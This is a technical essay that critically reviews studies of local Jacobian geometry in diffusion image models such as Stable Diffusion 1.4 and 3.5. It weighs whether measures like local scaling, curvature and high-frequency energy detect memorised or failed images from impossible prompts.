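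If LS counts every direction, the log-volume changes of the sampler and decoder add. When the sampler doubles a small volume and the decoder multiplies it by 1.5, the pipeline multiplies it by 3, and its LS is ln 2 + ln 1.5. A decoder-only LS, used as a likelihood, therefore omits the probability of the latent under the diffusion model. That probability is the pipeline's prior term, and it reflects what the model has learned about dogs, hands and penguins. Rotation follows no such simple rule, because the pipeline's most sensitive direction depends on how the stretching in the sampler lines up with the stretching in the decoder. The LC of one part can therefore differ greatly from the LC of the whole.

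Rao and colleagues found a connection between the decoder's geometry and memorisation by the diffusion model, even though the decoder usually plays no direct part in fitting that model, because developers train the autoencoder first and freeze it. They grouped pictures by the decoder's log-volume and ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given picture was in the training data. The attacks worked better in the groups with higher log-volume, except at the early timesteps on ImageNet, where the order changed. The size of the effect varied, and it was small for CelebA, whose log-volumes were almost uniform. Memorising a training picture is a different fault from drawing an impossible one, so this result is a reason to study decoder geometry but not yet evidence that it detects failures.

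Computing time has probably influenced the choice of map as well. Humayun and colleagues needed about 3.9 seconds per sample to compute LS and local rank on Google's TPU v3 chips, and 0.1 seconds for their region count. Measuring a sampler by finite differences requires running it repeatedly. A 50-step sampler evaluates the denoising network 50 times to generate one image. Measuring one point with 20 random directions takes 21 complete runs, or 1,050 evaluations. Liang and colleagues' version of LC also needs V₁ at neighbouring points, which brings the total to 6,300 evaluations with five neighbours.

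## What did local geometry reveal about Stable Diffusion 1.4?

Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model from 2022 that is now several generations old, was the subject of the first large-scale study of local geometry in a text-to-image generator. Humayun and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, measured LS, local rank and LC (as a count of regions) and looked for links with image quality, diversity and memorisation. They also asked whether the measures can be used to detect inputs outside a model's domain, meaning pictures from another dataset or latents far from those the model normally produces. They did not study prompts for impossible scenes, such as a flying penguin.

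### Near the training data and far from it

The simplest experiment uses a diffusion model trained on points in a plane that form a dinosaur. Because each input is only two numbers, the researchers could compute the measures over the whole input space. They counted inputs within 0.05 units of the training data as on the manifold and all others as off it. They compared the two groups' average measures at six stages of training, from 23 steps to 125,000.

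The gap between the groups grew with training. In the trained model, at low noise levels, inputs near the dinosaur had lower LS, lower local rank and higher LC than inputs elsewhere. These differences were largest at about 17 percent of the maximum noise level. The lower LS and rank are expected because, near a thin line of data, a denoiser removes movement away from the line and keeps movement along it, so one of its two singular values is small.

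A second toy model learned nine separate clusters of points, and its LS was highest in the gaps between them. Mode interpolation, which blends distinct groups of training examples, would put impossible images in such gaps. High LS would be a promising warning sign if the pattern held for real pictures.

The next test used a Stable Diffusion U-Net trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Humayun and colleagues compared the LS of in-domain and out-of-domain datasets using t-tests, which assess whether two averages differ by more than chance. The difference was significant at lower noise levels. However, the figure's label gives a range from half the maximum noise upwards, so these "lower" levels may be far from the toy model's 17 percent.

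A significant difference is also weak evidence that a detector would work, because with enough images even a tiny difference in averages becomes significant. Suppose two datasets have 10,000 images each, LS has a standard deviation of 20 in both, and the averages differ by 2. The t statistic is about 7, far above the usual cutoff of about 2. Yet a random image from the dataset with the higher average would have a higher LS than one from the other only 53 percent of the time, an AUROC of 0.53.

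A plot that combines all three measures looks more encouraging, because ImageNet photographs, the same kind of photographs with added noise, and chest X-rays form clusters that do not overlap. But the plot uses UMAP, a method that reduces several measurements to two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. These are also easy cases, since simple pixel statistics would probably separate X-rays and noisy pictures from ordinary photographs.

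### Between a fox, a cat and a dog

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers generated one latent from each of the prompts "a fox", "a cat" and "a dog", and examined the plane through all three. They measured the decoder, as they did for most of their Stable Diffusion results.

LS and LC were higher inside the triangle formed by the three latents than outside it, and local rank was lower. The decoded pictures inside the triangle were recognisable, although some contained artefacts. Local rank changed abruptly, and the spots where it was lowest gave good pictures. Outside the triangle, the pictures broke down with heavy artefacts despite their lower LS.

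This is the opposite of the dinosaur result, where unfamiliar inputs had higher LS, so high LS does not always mean that an input is unfamiliar. The results may differ because the dinosaur experiment measured a denoiser and this one measured a decoder. The choice of plane may also matter, but three prompts are too few to tell.

Both experiments link LC and local rank to image quality in the same direction, but a third links LC to quality in the opposite direction. In a small variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, images with higher LC had larger reconstruction errors, and the quality of generated digits fell as LC rose. In the fox, cat and dog plane, however, the legible region had high LC.

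Ordinary photographs suggest that the decoder's LS mainly follows visual detail. Among 20,000 ImageNet photographs, those with low LS tended to show the subject against a simple background, while those with high LS had busier scenes. In another test, the researchers applied 16 kinds of damage to 10,000 photographs at five strengths. Blurring the photographs or narrowing their range of colours lowered LS, while adding noise raised it. Equally damaged photographs can therefore have higher or lower LS than the clean original, depending on the kind of damage.

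### Diversity, preference and guidance

Humayun and colleagues then sorted 50,000 real and generated ImageNet images by LS and divided them into bins. They made the generated images at guidance strengths of 3, 5 and 7. They computed two scores for each bin.

The first, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Ten copies of one picture score 1, and ten completely different pictures score 10. Diversity rose from the lowest LS bins to the middle ones and fell in the highest. The researchers attribute the fall to anti-modes, the sparse regions between clusters that they had seen in the toy model. Bin size could also contribute, because a set's Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images in it, and extreme bins often contain few. The score describes the set as a whole and does not measure the quality of individual images.

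The second score does apply to single images and comes from RAHF, a model trained to predict how people would rate generated pictures. For generated images, predicted preference rose slightly with LS and then dropped in the highest bins, especially at lower guidance. In an August 2024 version of the paper, Humayun and colleagues describe the scores for real photographs as falling unevenly with LS and then recovering in the top bins. They caution that RAHF was trained on synthetic images and may be less reliable on photographs.

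Diversity rose and fell similarly in DiT-XL, a transformer that generates images from ImageNet class labels. In 5,120 generated pictures of dogs, high LS again went with visual complexity. This is early evidence that the link between LS and detail is not limited to U-Nets. The comparison is loose, though, because the DiT-XL measurements were of the transformer itself at zero noise, rather than a decoder.

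The measures also change with guidance strength. The researchers used 100 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and tracked the decoder's geometry through 50 denoising steps at guidance strengths from 0 to 9. Stronger guidance lowered local rank and average LS. Its effect on LC is unclear because the paper reports that LC rises with guidance, then a few sentences later that it falls.

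### What the memorised prompts showed

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Humayun and colleagues compared 100 such prompts with 100 ordinary COCO captions, using the same starting noise and a guidance strength of 7.5. The two groups' average geometry differed clearly during denoising, and LS was lower for the memorised prompts. Memorised pictures also took shape in fewer steps, as did strongly guided ones. The evidence is average curves with 95 percent confidence bands, so it describes groups of prompts and does not give a detection rate for single images.

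The local ranks in this experiment lie roughly between 118.8 and 119.8, just below the ceiling of 120 set by the number of random output mixtures. At a local rank of 119.5, the 120 singular values typically differ from their average by only about 9 percent. Random mixing tends to even them out whenever the decoder has far more than 120 active directions. Because the singular values are nearly equal, LS is close to 120 times the logarithm of their average. It therefore mostly measures how strongly the decoder responds overall and contains little information about which directions stretch more than others. A difference of 10 in LS corresponds to a change of about 9 percent in that overall response.

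### Steering by local scaling

If high LS goes with detail, raising LS during generation might add detail. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation, because LS already depends on first derivatives, so following its slope requires second derivatives. Humayun and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a separate network that estimates LS from a noisy latent. They encoded ImageNet photographs, added random amounts of noise, computed LS for each latent and divided the values into five classes for the network to predict. The largest training set had 800,000 latents. They report that measuring 100,000 latents took 173 hours on TPU v3 chips, far less than the 79,000 hours on A100 chips that they cite for training Stable Diffusion.

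At each denoising step, the sampler nudges the latent in the direction that the reward model associates with higher or lower LS. To test this, the researchers generated 2,560 pictures of dogs in varied settings and sorted them into ten bins by LS. They generated the pictures again with the same prompts and starting noise, this time steering towards higher LS. In most bins, LS, diversity and predicted preference all increased, even with a reward model trained on only 50,000 latents.

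The pictures gained texture, sharpness, contrast and background elements. One set of examples also shows a greater variety of artefacts. Steering the other way blurred the pictures and removed background detail.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. But the reward model may have learned to recognise texture, which correlates with LS, and the experiment would then show only that rewarding texture produces more of it. The improvements were largest in the bins that began with low LS. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since any disturbance that reshuffles the images would tend to raise LS in a group selected for low values. Steering towards a random target with equal strength would show how much of the gain this effect explains.

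A later method controls detail without a reward model. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, set a target for the likelihood of the picture and multiply the learned score (the direction of rising probability) by

η = 1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ · score‖²

Here D is the number of values in the latent and σ is the noise level. The user chooses q, the target's rank among typical likelihoods, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into standard deviations. For a latent with 16,384 values and q = 0.99, √(2D) is about 181 and Φ⁻¹(q) is 2.33. When the latent is mostly noise, the denominator is close to D, so η is about 1.026. This 2.6 percent increase in the score is enough to aim for an unusually smooth picture. A low q adds detail. The sampler already computes the score, so the method requires no extra computation. Karczewski and colleagues demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on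 EDM2, an ImageNet model.

### Why a single cutoff does not work

A rise followed by a fall makes it harder to flag bad images by their LS. Suppose ten images have LS ranks from 1 to 10, and the failures are those ranked 1, 2, 9 and 10. Two failures rank above all six normal images, and the other two rank below them. The failure therefore has the higher LS in 12 of the 24 pairs of a failure and a normal image, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 even though LS perfectly determines which images fail. Scoring each image by its distance from the middle of the ranking would raise the AUROC to 1.

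Research on likelihood supports the idea that both extremes are bad. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that searches for the most likely images. It produced blank images, blurs or cartoon-like drawings, depending on the noise level at which the search began, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images. According to earlier work they cite, very unlikely samples are broken images. Between these extremes, lower likelihood mostly means more detail.

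A detector based on distance from the middle needs an estimate of the middle, which varies with subject and guidance. Karczewski and colleagues found clearly different likelihoods for EDM2's pictures of foxes and of whistles, so one fixed band for all subjects could flag a good picture merely because of what it shows. Stronger guidance lowers LS, which shifts the band. A low value may also come from a memorised picture or from a flawless one with a plain background. A developer could calibrate a band for each prompt by generating many images from it, but this would be slow at nearly four seconds per measurement. It would also fail for a prompt whose images are mostly wrong, because the band would then be centred on the failures.

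### Later work on old and new models

Humayun and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits with different amounts of added noise. During training, LS fell and LC rose by amounts that depended on the noise. They conclude that anyone comparing the geometry of two separately trained models has to take their training into account, which is a reason not to apply one model's numbers to another.

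Later studies of memorisation have extended the approach, often still using Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for steering the model away from copying by acting on the local Jacobian. The method substantially reduced similarity to the training images but slightly worsened the match to the prompt. It changed images from ordinary prompts less, which suggests that it responds to geometry specific to memorisation.

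Memorisation can also affect just part of a picture. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) maps the affected regions in Stable Diffusion by measuring curvature separately for each coordinate, and locates them better than an earlier attention-based method. An extra finger also affects only part of a picture, so a single LS value for the whole picture could easily miss it.

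Liang and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. LS still tracked fine detail there, but their LC is the rotation measure, so it does not test the earlier LC results. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, using LS alone to separate impossible prompts from ordinary ones gave an AUROC of 0.199, meaning the impossible prompts usually had lower LS.

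## What changes inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 when a prompt asks for something impossible?

Most experiments in Liang and colleagues' ICML 2026 study use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compare images from ordinary prompts with images from OOD prompts. LC and PHFE rise and fall together across the ordinary images but barely do so across the OOD ones. The researchers call this loss of correlation geometric decoupling. In their interpretation, the model bends its map sharply to reconcile contradictory demands, and the curvature is "wasted" because it adds no visible detail.

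The drop in correlation looks real for the prompts tested. The interpretation is less well supported, and some of the best evidence against it is in the paper's own tables.

### Prompts that differ in more than the contradiction

An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt may describe something that breaks a law of physics, a material that behaves wrongly, an animal with a body part or ability it lacks in reality, or something of the wrong scale or shape. Each OOD prompt has a partner that describes the same subject in a possible form. The pairs include a melting chair and a solid one, a jelly-like spoon and an ordinary one, and a flying penguin and a swimming one. Both images in a pair use the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise.

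The paired prompts printed by Liang and colleagues differ in more than the contradiction, although the paper says they share subject, composition, lighting and approximate length. The toothless chicken's prompt describes a photorealistic portrait on a farm in soft daylight, while the toothed chicken's includes "scientific illustration style". The ordinary fish swims in a river among plants, while the fish with legs walks across a desert, and its prompt adds "speculative biology concept". The penguin's setting changes from under the sea to the sky above snowy mountains. The OOD prompts are also longer, at 22, 25 and 29 words, compared with 18, 22 and 23 for the ordinary ones.

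Style alone can change the amount of fine detail in a picture. *Balanced Image Stylization with Style Matching Score* (2025) compared 90,000 real-world images with several thousand in two anime styles and found less fine detail in the anime. A difference in detail between the toothed and toothless chickens may therefore come from style rather than the teeth. We can't infer the direction of any bias from the anime result, because a scientific illustration might have more or less detail than a photograph.

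A better control would keep the setting and style and replace only the impossible subject. An albatross could fly over the same mountains, and a real salamander could walk on the same sand.

### The drop in correlation

For the main test, Liang and colleagues pooled 900 images per condition. They drew 500 at random from each pool, computed the correlations, and repeated this ten times. They also report correlations for individual pairs of prompts.

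| Prompts | LC with PHFE, ordinary | LC with PHFE, OOD | LS with PHFE, ordinary | LS with PHFE, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.413 | 0.083 | 0.836 | 0.824 |
| Chair / melting chair | 0.389 | −0.069 | 0.823 | 0.782 |
| Spoon / jelly-like spoon | 0.549 | 0.140 | 0.747 | 0.701 |
| Cat / cat with large human-like eyes | 0.546 | 0.156 | 0.785 | 0.567 |

The drop for each of the three pairs is larger than the drop for the whole pool. This rules out one simple artefact, in which mixing subjects creates a correlation that is absent within each subject or hides one that is present. The stability of LS in the pooled figures does not hold for every subject, since its correlation with PHFE fell by 0.22 for the cat.

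The reported spread across the ten draws is about 0.03 to 0.04 for LC and PHFE, but the draws overlap, so they are not independent. Two random sets of 500 from the same 900 images share about 278 images. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed pool like this would produce a spread of about 0.03 whatever the images showed. The spread measures how much the result depends on which of the 900 images are drawn, and does not show how the result would change with new prompts.

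The difference of 0.33 is still far too large to be sampling noise, since its standard error would be about 0.05 with 900 independent images per condition. Larger runs with 1,000 and 2,000 images gave almost the same correlations.

The small number of prompts is a more serious limit. One passage suggests that each prompt supplied 100 images, which would mean only nine prompts per condition. Liang and colleagues reply that they tested many seeds, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove the global stability of the latent space. But testing many seeds for a melting chair only makes the result for melting chairs more precise. One counterexample can show that the map isn't smooth everywhere, but not that contradictions in general cause decoupling.

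The per-prompt figures are less precise, with spreads of 0.08 to 0.16. But all three prompts showed large drops, so the effect likely extends to at least some other prompts of this kind.

### Does rotation encode detail in the first place?

Calling the rotation of the most sensitive direction, V₁, "wasted" assumes that it does something useful under ordinary prompts. Liang and colleagues infer this from the correlation of 0.413 between rotation (LC) and detail in the change image (PHFE). But LC also correlates with how much the latents stretch (LS), at 0.606, and LS correlates with PHFE at 0.836. Images whose latents stretch more could therefore have both more rotation and more detail, with no direct link between the two.

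A partial correlation estimates what remains between two quantities after removing what each shares with a third:

r(LC, PHFE given LS) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between LC and PHFE, r₂ between LC and LS, and r₃ between LS and PHFE. For ordinary prompts, the numerator is 0.413 − 0.606 × 0.836 = −0.094, and the partial correlation is about −0.21. For OOD prompts, where LC correlates with LS at only 0.296, the partial correlation is about −0.30. Among images with similar LS, those with more rotation tend to have slightly less fine detail in the change image, even when the prompt is ordinary. The partial correlation is also negative in both conditions for the chair and the spoon, the pairs with all three correlations available.

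This calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as if they described straight-line relationships, but it still removes most of the support for the idea that rotation normally encodes detail. If LC were related to PHFE only through LS, the expected correlation would fall from 0.507 to 0.244, a drop of 0.263, which is about four-fifths of the drop Liang and colleagues observed. Under OOD prompts, rotation mainly stops tracking how strongly the map stretches, and the weaker link to detail largely follows from that.

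### The principal direction turns less

The interpretation also requires a lot of rotation under OOD prompts. In Liang and colleagues' detection test, however, LC was slightly lower for OOD images more often than not, and LS was usually much lower. These results contradict the "abnormal surge" they describe in both LC and LS, and they say when discussing the test that OOD prompts do not systematically shift LC.

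Their isolation scores support the same conclusion. The cosines used to calculate the score also give a rough estimate of how far V₁ turned between neighbouring points. The last column below combines the average cosines for the first four secondary axes that Liang and colleagues list.

| Pair | Isolation score, ordinary → OOD | Cosine with second axis | Approximate turn of V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish / fish with legs | 4.37 → 5.04 | 0.150 → 0.125 | 10.0° → 8.3° |
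| Chair / melting chair | 4.91 → 6.45 | 0.140 → 0.084 | 9.3° → 5.7° |
| Penguin / flying penguin | 6.39 → 6.61 | 0.103 → 0.085 | 6.9° → 5.6° |

In all three pairs, V₁ turns less under the OOD prompt. If the step between neighbouring points is the same, LC should fall by nearly 40 percent for the chair and by a little under 20 percent for the fish and the penguin. Liang and colleagues describe the higher isolation scores as "tunnel vision", in which the map locks onto one axis. If the map does lock onto one axis, that direction can't also be rotating unusually fast.

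In some of these figures, the subject affects the isolation score more than the contradiction does. An ordinary swimming penguin scores higher than a fish with legs, and making the penguin fly raises its score by only 0.22, compared with a spread of about 2 between images.

Less rotation might explain part of the lost correlation, because noise hides a quantity's relationship with anything else when that quantity varies little from image to image. For the chair, the standard deviation of the cosine with the second axis fell from 0.097 to 0.056. If LC's spread shrank in the same proportion and everything else stayed the same, the chair's correlation would fall from 0.389 to about 0.24 in a simple straight-line model. It actually fell to −0.069, so the narrower range would account for perhaps a third of the drop.

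The heatmaps, which seem to be the most direct evidence for the researchers' account, show sensitivity, a different quantity from the rotation of V₁. Their captions describe the bright spots on the toothed chicken's beak, the melting parts of the chair and the penguin's wings as areas of extreme curvature, but according to an appendix, the "LC-Map" displays the size of the Jacobian at each pixel. LC is a single number for the whole latent, and the method has no step for dividing it among pixels. The maps do suggest that the contradictory parts of these selected pictures respond strongly to small changes. But a beak full of small teeth has many edges, and moving an edge slightly changes its pixels a great deal, which may explain the brightness there.

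### How stable is "the same" direction?

Liang and colleagues also compared V₁ between the two images of each pair, which were generated from the same seed with different prompts. Over 1,000 pairs, the average absolute cosine was 0.731. They conclude that OOD prompts leave the principal axis intact and that only its function fails.

A cosine of 0.731 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, several times the turn between neighbouring points, so the two directions are not "the exact same V₁ axis" that the paper describes. They are still far more alike than expected by chance. For example, two unrelated directions in a subspace of 20 random directions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.18.

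The similarity may also come mostly from one very sensitive direction that affects every picture, such as a shift in overall colour, rather than from the chicken or the penguin. If the researchers used the same random subspace for both images, the part of this direction inside the subspace would dominate V₁ in both. Comparing V₁ between unrelated ordinary images, using one fixed subspace, would show how much similarity to expect without a shared subject or seed.

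### More detail in the change, about the same in the picture

The median PHFE rose 59.5 percent, from 158.5 under ordinary prompts to 252.8 under OOD prompts. Fine detail in the finished pictures, measured with the same Laplacian filter, rose only 9 percent, from 0.0120 to 0.0131. Liang and colleagues define transfer efficiency as the detail in the picture divided by PHFE. Based on the medians, it fell by about a third.

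The name implies that detail in the change image is an input that should produce detail in the picture. The definitions do not require this, because PHFE describes the change rather than the picture. PHFE is also a variance, so a 59.5 percent increase means the typical fine-scale change grew by about 26 percent.

The researchers' rule for recognising decoupling is high LC with low PHFE. Under out-of-distribution prompts, LC hardly changed and PHFE rose, and that rise is hard to reconcile with the rule.

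Fine detail in the finished pictures was less concentrated under OOD prompts. The 5 percent of pixels with the strongest Laplacian response accounted for 49.3 percent of the total response, compared with 53.0 percent under ordinary prompts. The gap narrows as more pixels are included, and for the top 20 percent it reverses slightly, to 81.5 percent under OOD prompts and 81.3 percent under ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues interpret the more even spread as noise-like.

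A simpler explanation could be the wording of the prompts. A portrait photograph usually has a sharp subject and a blurred background, which concentrates detail in a few places, while an illustration or a desert may have texture nearly everywhere. The prompts as printed differ most in these respects, so their wording is most likely to have affected the results for PHFE and the spread of detail. It is less likely to explain the correlations, because every image from a given prompt has the same style words, although those words could still affect how much the measures vary.

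### Choosing seeds by their results

Liang and colleagues say they isolate "Confirmed Hallucinations" by selecting seeds. This helps them study failures, because many OOD prompts produce realistic pictures. But according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), certain seeds consistently produce greyscale images, borders or large areas of sky, and seeds also influence the size and position of objects. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that some seeds lead to much more accurate compositions than others. Keeping only the seeds that produced failures is therefore likely to select an unusual set of layouts too. Using the same seeds for the ordinary prompts only partly corrects for this, because the seeds were chosen for how they behaved with the OOD prompt.

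Selecting only failures can also weaken a correlation by itself. In a hypothetical set of eight images from one prompt, three have high LC and high PHFE, three have low values of both, one has only high LC, and one has only high PHFE. The correlation is 0.5. If an image fails whenever at least one of the two values is high, keeping only the five failures removes the three images with two low values, and the correlation drops to −0.25. The map behaves the same way for every image in this example, so the apparent decoupling comes entirely from the selection.

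This bias arises only if failure depends on LC or PHFE, as the researchers propose. It is unclear how many of the 900 images they selected this way, so the size of the bias is unknown.

A much better experiment would be to generate several hundred flying penguins from one prompt, keep them all, have people label the malformed ones, and compare those with the well-drawn ones. The style, setting and length of the prompt would then be the same for both groups. Liang and colleagues give no figures for OOD prompts that produced normal pictures.

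### Longer paths between pictures

The last group of experiments went beyond the immediate neighbourhood of a latent. The researchers drew two random noise arrays and moved from one to the other in 20 steps, running the full sampler at each point and recording the final latent. They did this twice for each pair of arrays, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the OOD prompt.

The route through the noise follows an arc, which keeps the length of the array roughly constant. Almost every random array of 262,144 numbers has a length close to 512. Halfway along a straight line between two of them, the length would be only about 362, and the model would receive an input unlike any noise it normally starts from. Landolsi and Kahl explain in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) that such inputs give washed-out pictures with little detail.

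Paths through the final latents were 18.3 percent longer under OOD prompts, while the straight-line distance between their ends was almost unchanged. Tortuosity, the path length divided by that distance, rose by 15.0 percent, from 5.70 to 6.45 according to the conference poster by Liang and colleagues. Paths are therefore very roundabout even under ordinary prompts. The arc through the noise has a tortuosity of only about 1.11, so the sampler adds most of the detours whether or not the prompt is OOD.

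The OOD paths are longer because their steps are longer all along the path, and the step sizes give little support for the severe local "shocks" that Liang and colleagues describe. Under OOD prompts, the average step grew from 0.259 to 0.304, or 17 percent, while the largest step grew from 0.530 to 0.568, or 7 percent. The largest step therefore fell from 2.0 to 1.9 times the average. The OOD path had the larger maximum step in 57 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

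A flaw in the interpolation is an unlikely cause. Landolsi and Kahl studied such flaws in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, using noise arrays recovered by running the sampler backwards from finished pictures. These arrays have a small bias in their channel averages. When many are averaged and the result is rescaled to normal length, the bias grows with the square root of their number, and the pictures degrade. They saw no such degradation with purely random noise. Liang and colleagues used purely random noise, and both prompts followed the same arc.

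Another possible explanation is that OOD prompts allow more varied pictures. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025) found that more detailed prompts reduce the variety of images per prompt, including in Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found the same when it compared long prompts with versions cut to their first sentence or first three sentences. The OOD prompts are the longer ones here, so their length would tend to make their pictures less varied. The endpoints are two random pictures from the same prompt, and the distance between them is almost unchanged, which also counts against this explanation. However, distance between latents is a crude measure of variety and could miss differences in what the pictures show.

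It seems more plausible that the OOD paths cross more borders between kinds of picture. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) mapped such borders in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used one ordinary prompt, which asked only for a detailed, high-quality picture, and generated 60,000 images for each of three planes through the starting noise. The planes contained regions of similar pictures, separated by borders where a change of 0.00001 in the coordinates could turn a mountain into a lion. The borders showed similar patterns at every magnification, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

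A simple calculation explains why sharp borders form. Suppose the data are single numbers in two equal clusters, centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. Starting noise near zero has to go to one side or the other. Lobashev and colleagues show that two neighbouring points at the border separate at a rate of

λ = (β/2) · (1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴)

where β is the rate at which the training process adds noise. For σ = 0.5 the rate is 6.5β, and for σ = 0.1 it is about 4,950β. The tighter and more distinct the clusters, the more violently the map has to pull neighbouring points apart. No contradiction in the prompt is needed.

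A prompt for a flying penguin might produce a flying penguin, a penguin standing on the snow, or another seabird in flight. A path that switches repeatedly between these would be long even if the sampler drew every bird correctly. Such switching would also fit the step sizes, since more frequent jumps of ordinary size would raise the average step more than the largest one. In that case the contradiction would lengthen the path, but the length would not be a sign of broken structure. Labelling the pictures along each path would show whether the extra length comes from changes of subject or from malformed birds.

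Guidance could also contribute. It amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and that difference may be larger for an unusual request. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy experiment that the same guidance setting can have opposite effects on different prompts. Their data form four clusters: white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. They asked a model trained only on full descriptions, such as "white cat", for "cat". Raising guidance from 1 to 3 pushed its samples into a nearly empty region and increased their distance from the correct distribution from 2.48 to 14.41. They then asked a model trained only on single words for "black dog", and the same increase in guidance reduced the distance from 6.64 to 1.32. Liang and colleagues used the same sampler settings for both prompts, but guidance may still have affected the two differently. Repeating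 the interpolation with guidance switched off would test this directly.

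## Can these measures flag a single failed image?

To flag a failed image, a developer needs a score that can be computed for that image alone and compared with a cutoff. Geometric decoupling does not directly provide one, because it is the difference between two correlations, each calculated over hundreds of images. Liang and colleagues turn it into a score by dividing LC by PHFE, and report that this ratio separates OOD images from ordinary ones fairly well. The ratio seems to contain a signal, but probably not the one they describe, and their test cannot show that it detects failed images.

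### Why a lost correlation is not a detector

Suppose four ordinary images have LC values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and identical PHFE values. Four OOD images have the same LC values, but their PHFE values are 2, 4, 1 and 3. The Spearman correlation between LC and PHFE is 1 for the ordinary images and 0 for the OOD ones, so the decoupling is complete. The ratio LC/PHFE is 1 for every ordinary image, and 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 1.33 for the OOD images. An OOD image has the higher ratio in 8 of the 16 pairings with an ordinary image, so the ratio's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

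A different score, the gap between LC and PHFE, would work here because it is zero for every ordinary image and at least 1 for every OOD image. But this depends on the perfect correlation in the ordinary group. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.413 in the ordinary group to 0.083 in the OOD group, so the ordinary images are also widely scattered.

Suppose the logarithms of LC and PHFE follow bell curves with the same averages and spreads in both groups, and only the correlation drops. The best possible score for flagging a single image would then reach an AUROC of about 0.59. The ratio's AUROC would stay at exactly 0.5, because its logarithm is the difference between the two logarithms, which would have the same average in both groups. If the ratio's AUROC is well above 0.5, the typical level of LC or PHFE must have changed too.

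### Which part of the ratio does the work?

The detection test used 500 ordinary and 500 OOD images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The last column below shows the AUROC for each score, using whichever direction gives the higher value.

| Score | Published AUROC | Liang and colleagues' verdict | AUROC in the better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS | 0.199 | Fails | 0.801 |
| LC | 0.427 | Fails | 0.573 |
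| LC/PHFE | 0.816 | Works | 0.816 |

LS still works if its sign is reversed, which turns 0.199 into 0.801. The ratio scores only 0.015 higher than reversed LS, a small advantage given that each of these two scores has a standard error of about 0.014 with 500 images in each group. However, the developer has to choose the sign before testing new images, and the right choice might not be the same for every kind of prompt.

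LC is a weak detector in either direction. This suggests that most of the ratio's detection power comes from PHFE, but Liang and colleagues give no AUROC for PHFE alone.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of PHFE's AUROC on its own. I again assume bell curves with equal spreads in both groups, and a correlation of 0.25 between log LC and log PHFE, the average of the two published values. The ratio's AUROC of 0.816 then means that the group averages of the log ratio are 1.27 standard deviations apart. For LC the gap is only 0.26, and it makes the ratio's gap smaller, so PHFE has to account for the whole difference and offset LC as well. In its better direction, PHFE alone would have an AUROC of about 0.90 if log LC and log PHFE vary equally, about 0.84 if log LC varies half as much, and close to 0.816 if log LC hardly varies at all.

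On these assumptions, including LC does not meaningfully help the detector and may make it worse. Liang and colleagues think the ratio's success confirms decoupling. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of images differ in how strongly they respond to a small change in the latent. LS and PHFE both depend on that response through the largest singular value, which would also explain why LS does nearly as well as the ratio.

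### Two results that point in opposite directions

The detection result conflicts with the 59.5 percent rise in median PHFE under OOD prompts. LC barely differs between the groups, so the rise in PHFE should make the typical ratio about 37 percent lower for OOD images and put its AUROC below 0.5.

A reversed label could explain this. If the program treated ordinary images as the class to detect, 0.816 would be the chance that an ordinary image has the higher ratio. OOD images would have higher PHFE, as the medians show, and higher LS, as expected from its strong correlation with PHFE. They would also have slightly higher LC, which fits the "abnormal surge" that Liang and colleagues describe but not their isolation scores.

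Reversing the labels would leave the AUROC just as far from 0.5, but the interpretation would no longer hold. Liang and colleagues treat high LC with low PHFE, and therefore a high ratio, as the sign of decoupling. With the labels reversed, OOD images would have low ratios, mainly because moving along the most sensitive direction changes more fine detail in them. The reversal would also contradict the usual reading of the LS result, that images from impossible prompts have lower LS.

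The two tests may instead have used different images. PHFE could rise for one set of OOD prompts and fall for another, in which case a detector cutoff that worked on one set would flag the wrong images in the other. A change in the formula is a less likely explanation. Liang and colleagues also define PHFE using the average absolute Laplacian response instead of its variance, but switching between the two should rarely reverse a difference this large.

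A reversed label seems the simplest explanation, because that one change reconciles most of the figures. The conference poster doesn't confirm or rule this out, since it repeats the rise in PHFE and the three AUROCs unchanged. Liang and colleagues have released their code, and computing the ratio already requires a PHFE value for each image. Anyone with the original measurements could therefore add one line of code to calculate the AUROC for PHFE alone and see which group has the higher values.

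### A type of prompt or a failed picture?

The test labels an image OOD because of its prompt, so without human labels it cannot show that the ratio detects failures. Liang and colleagues call the method annotation-free, which is accurate for computing the ratio.

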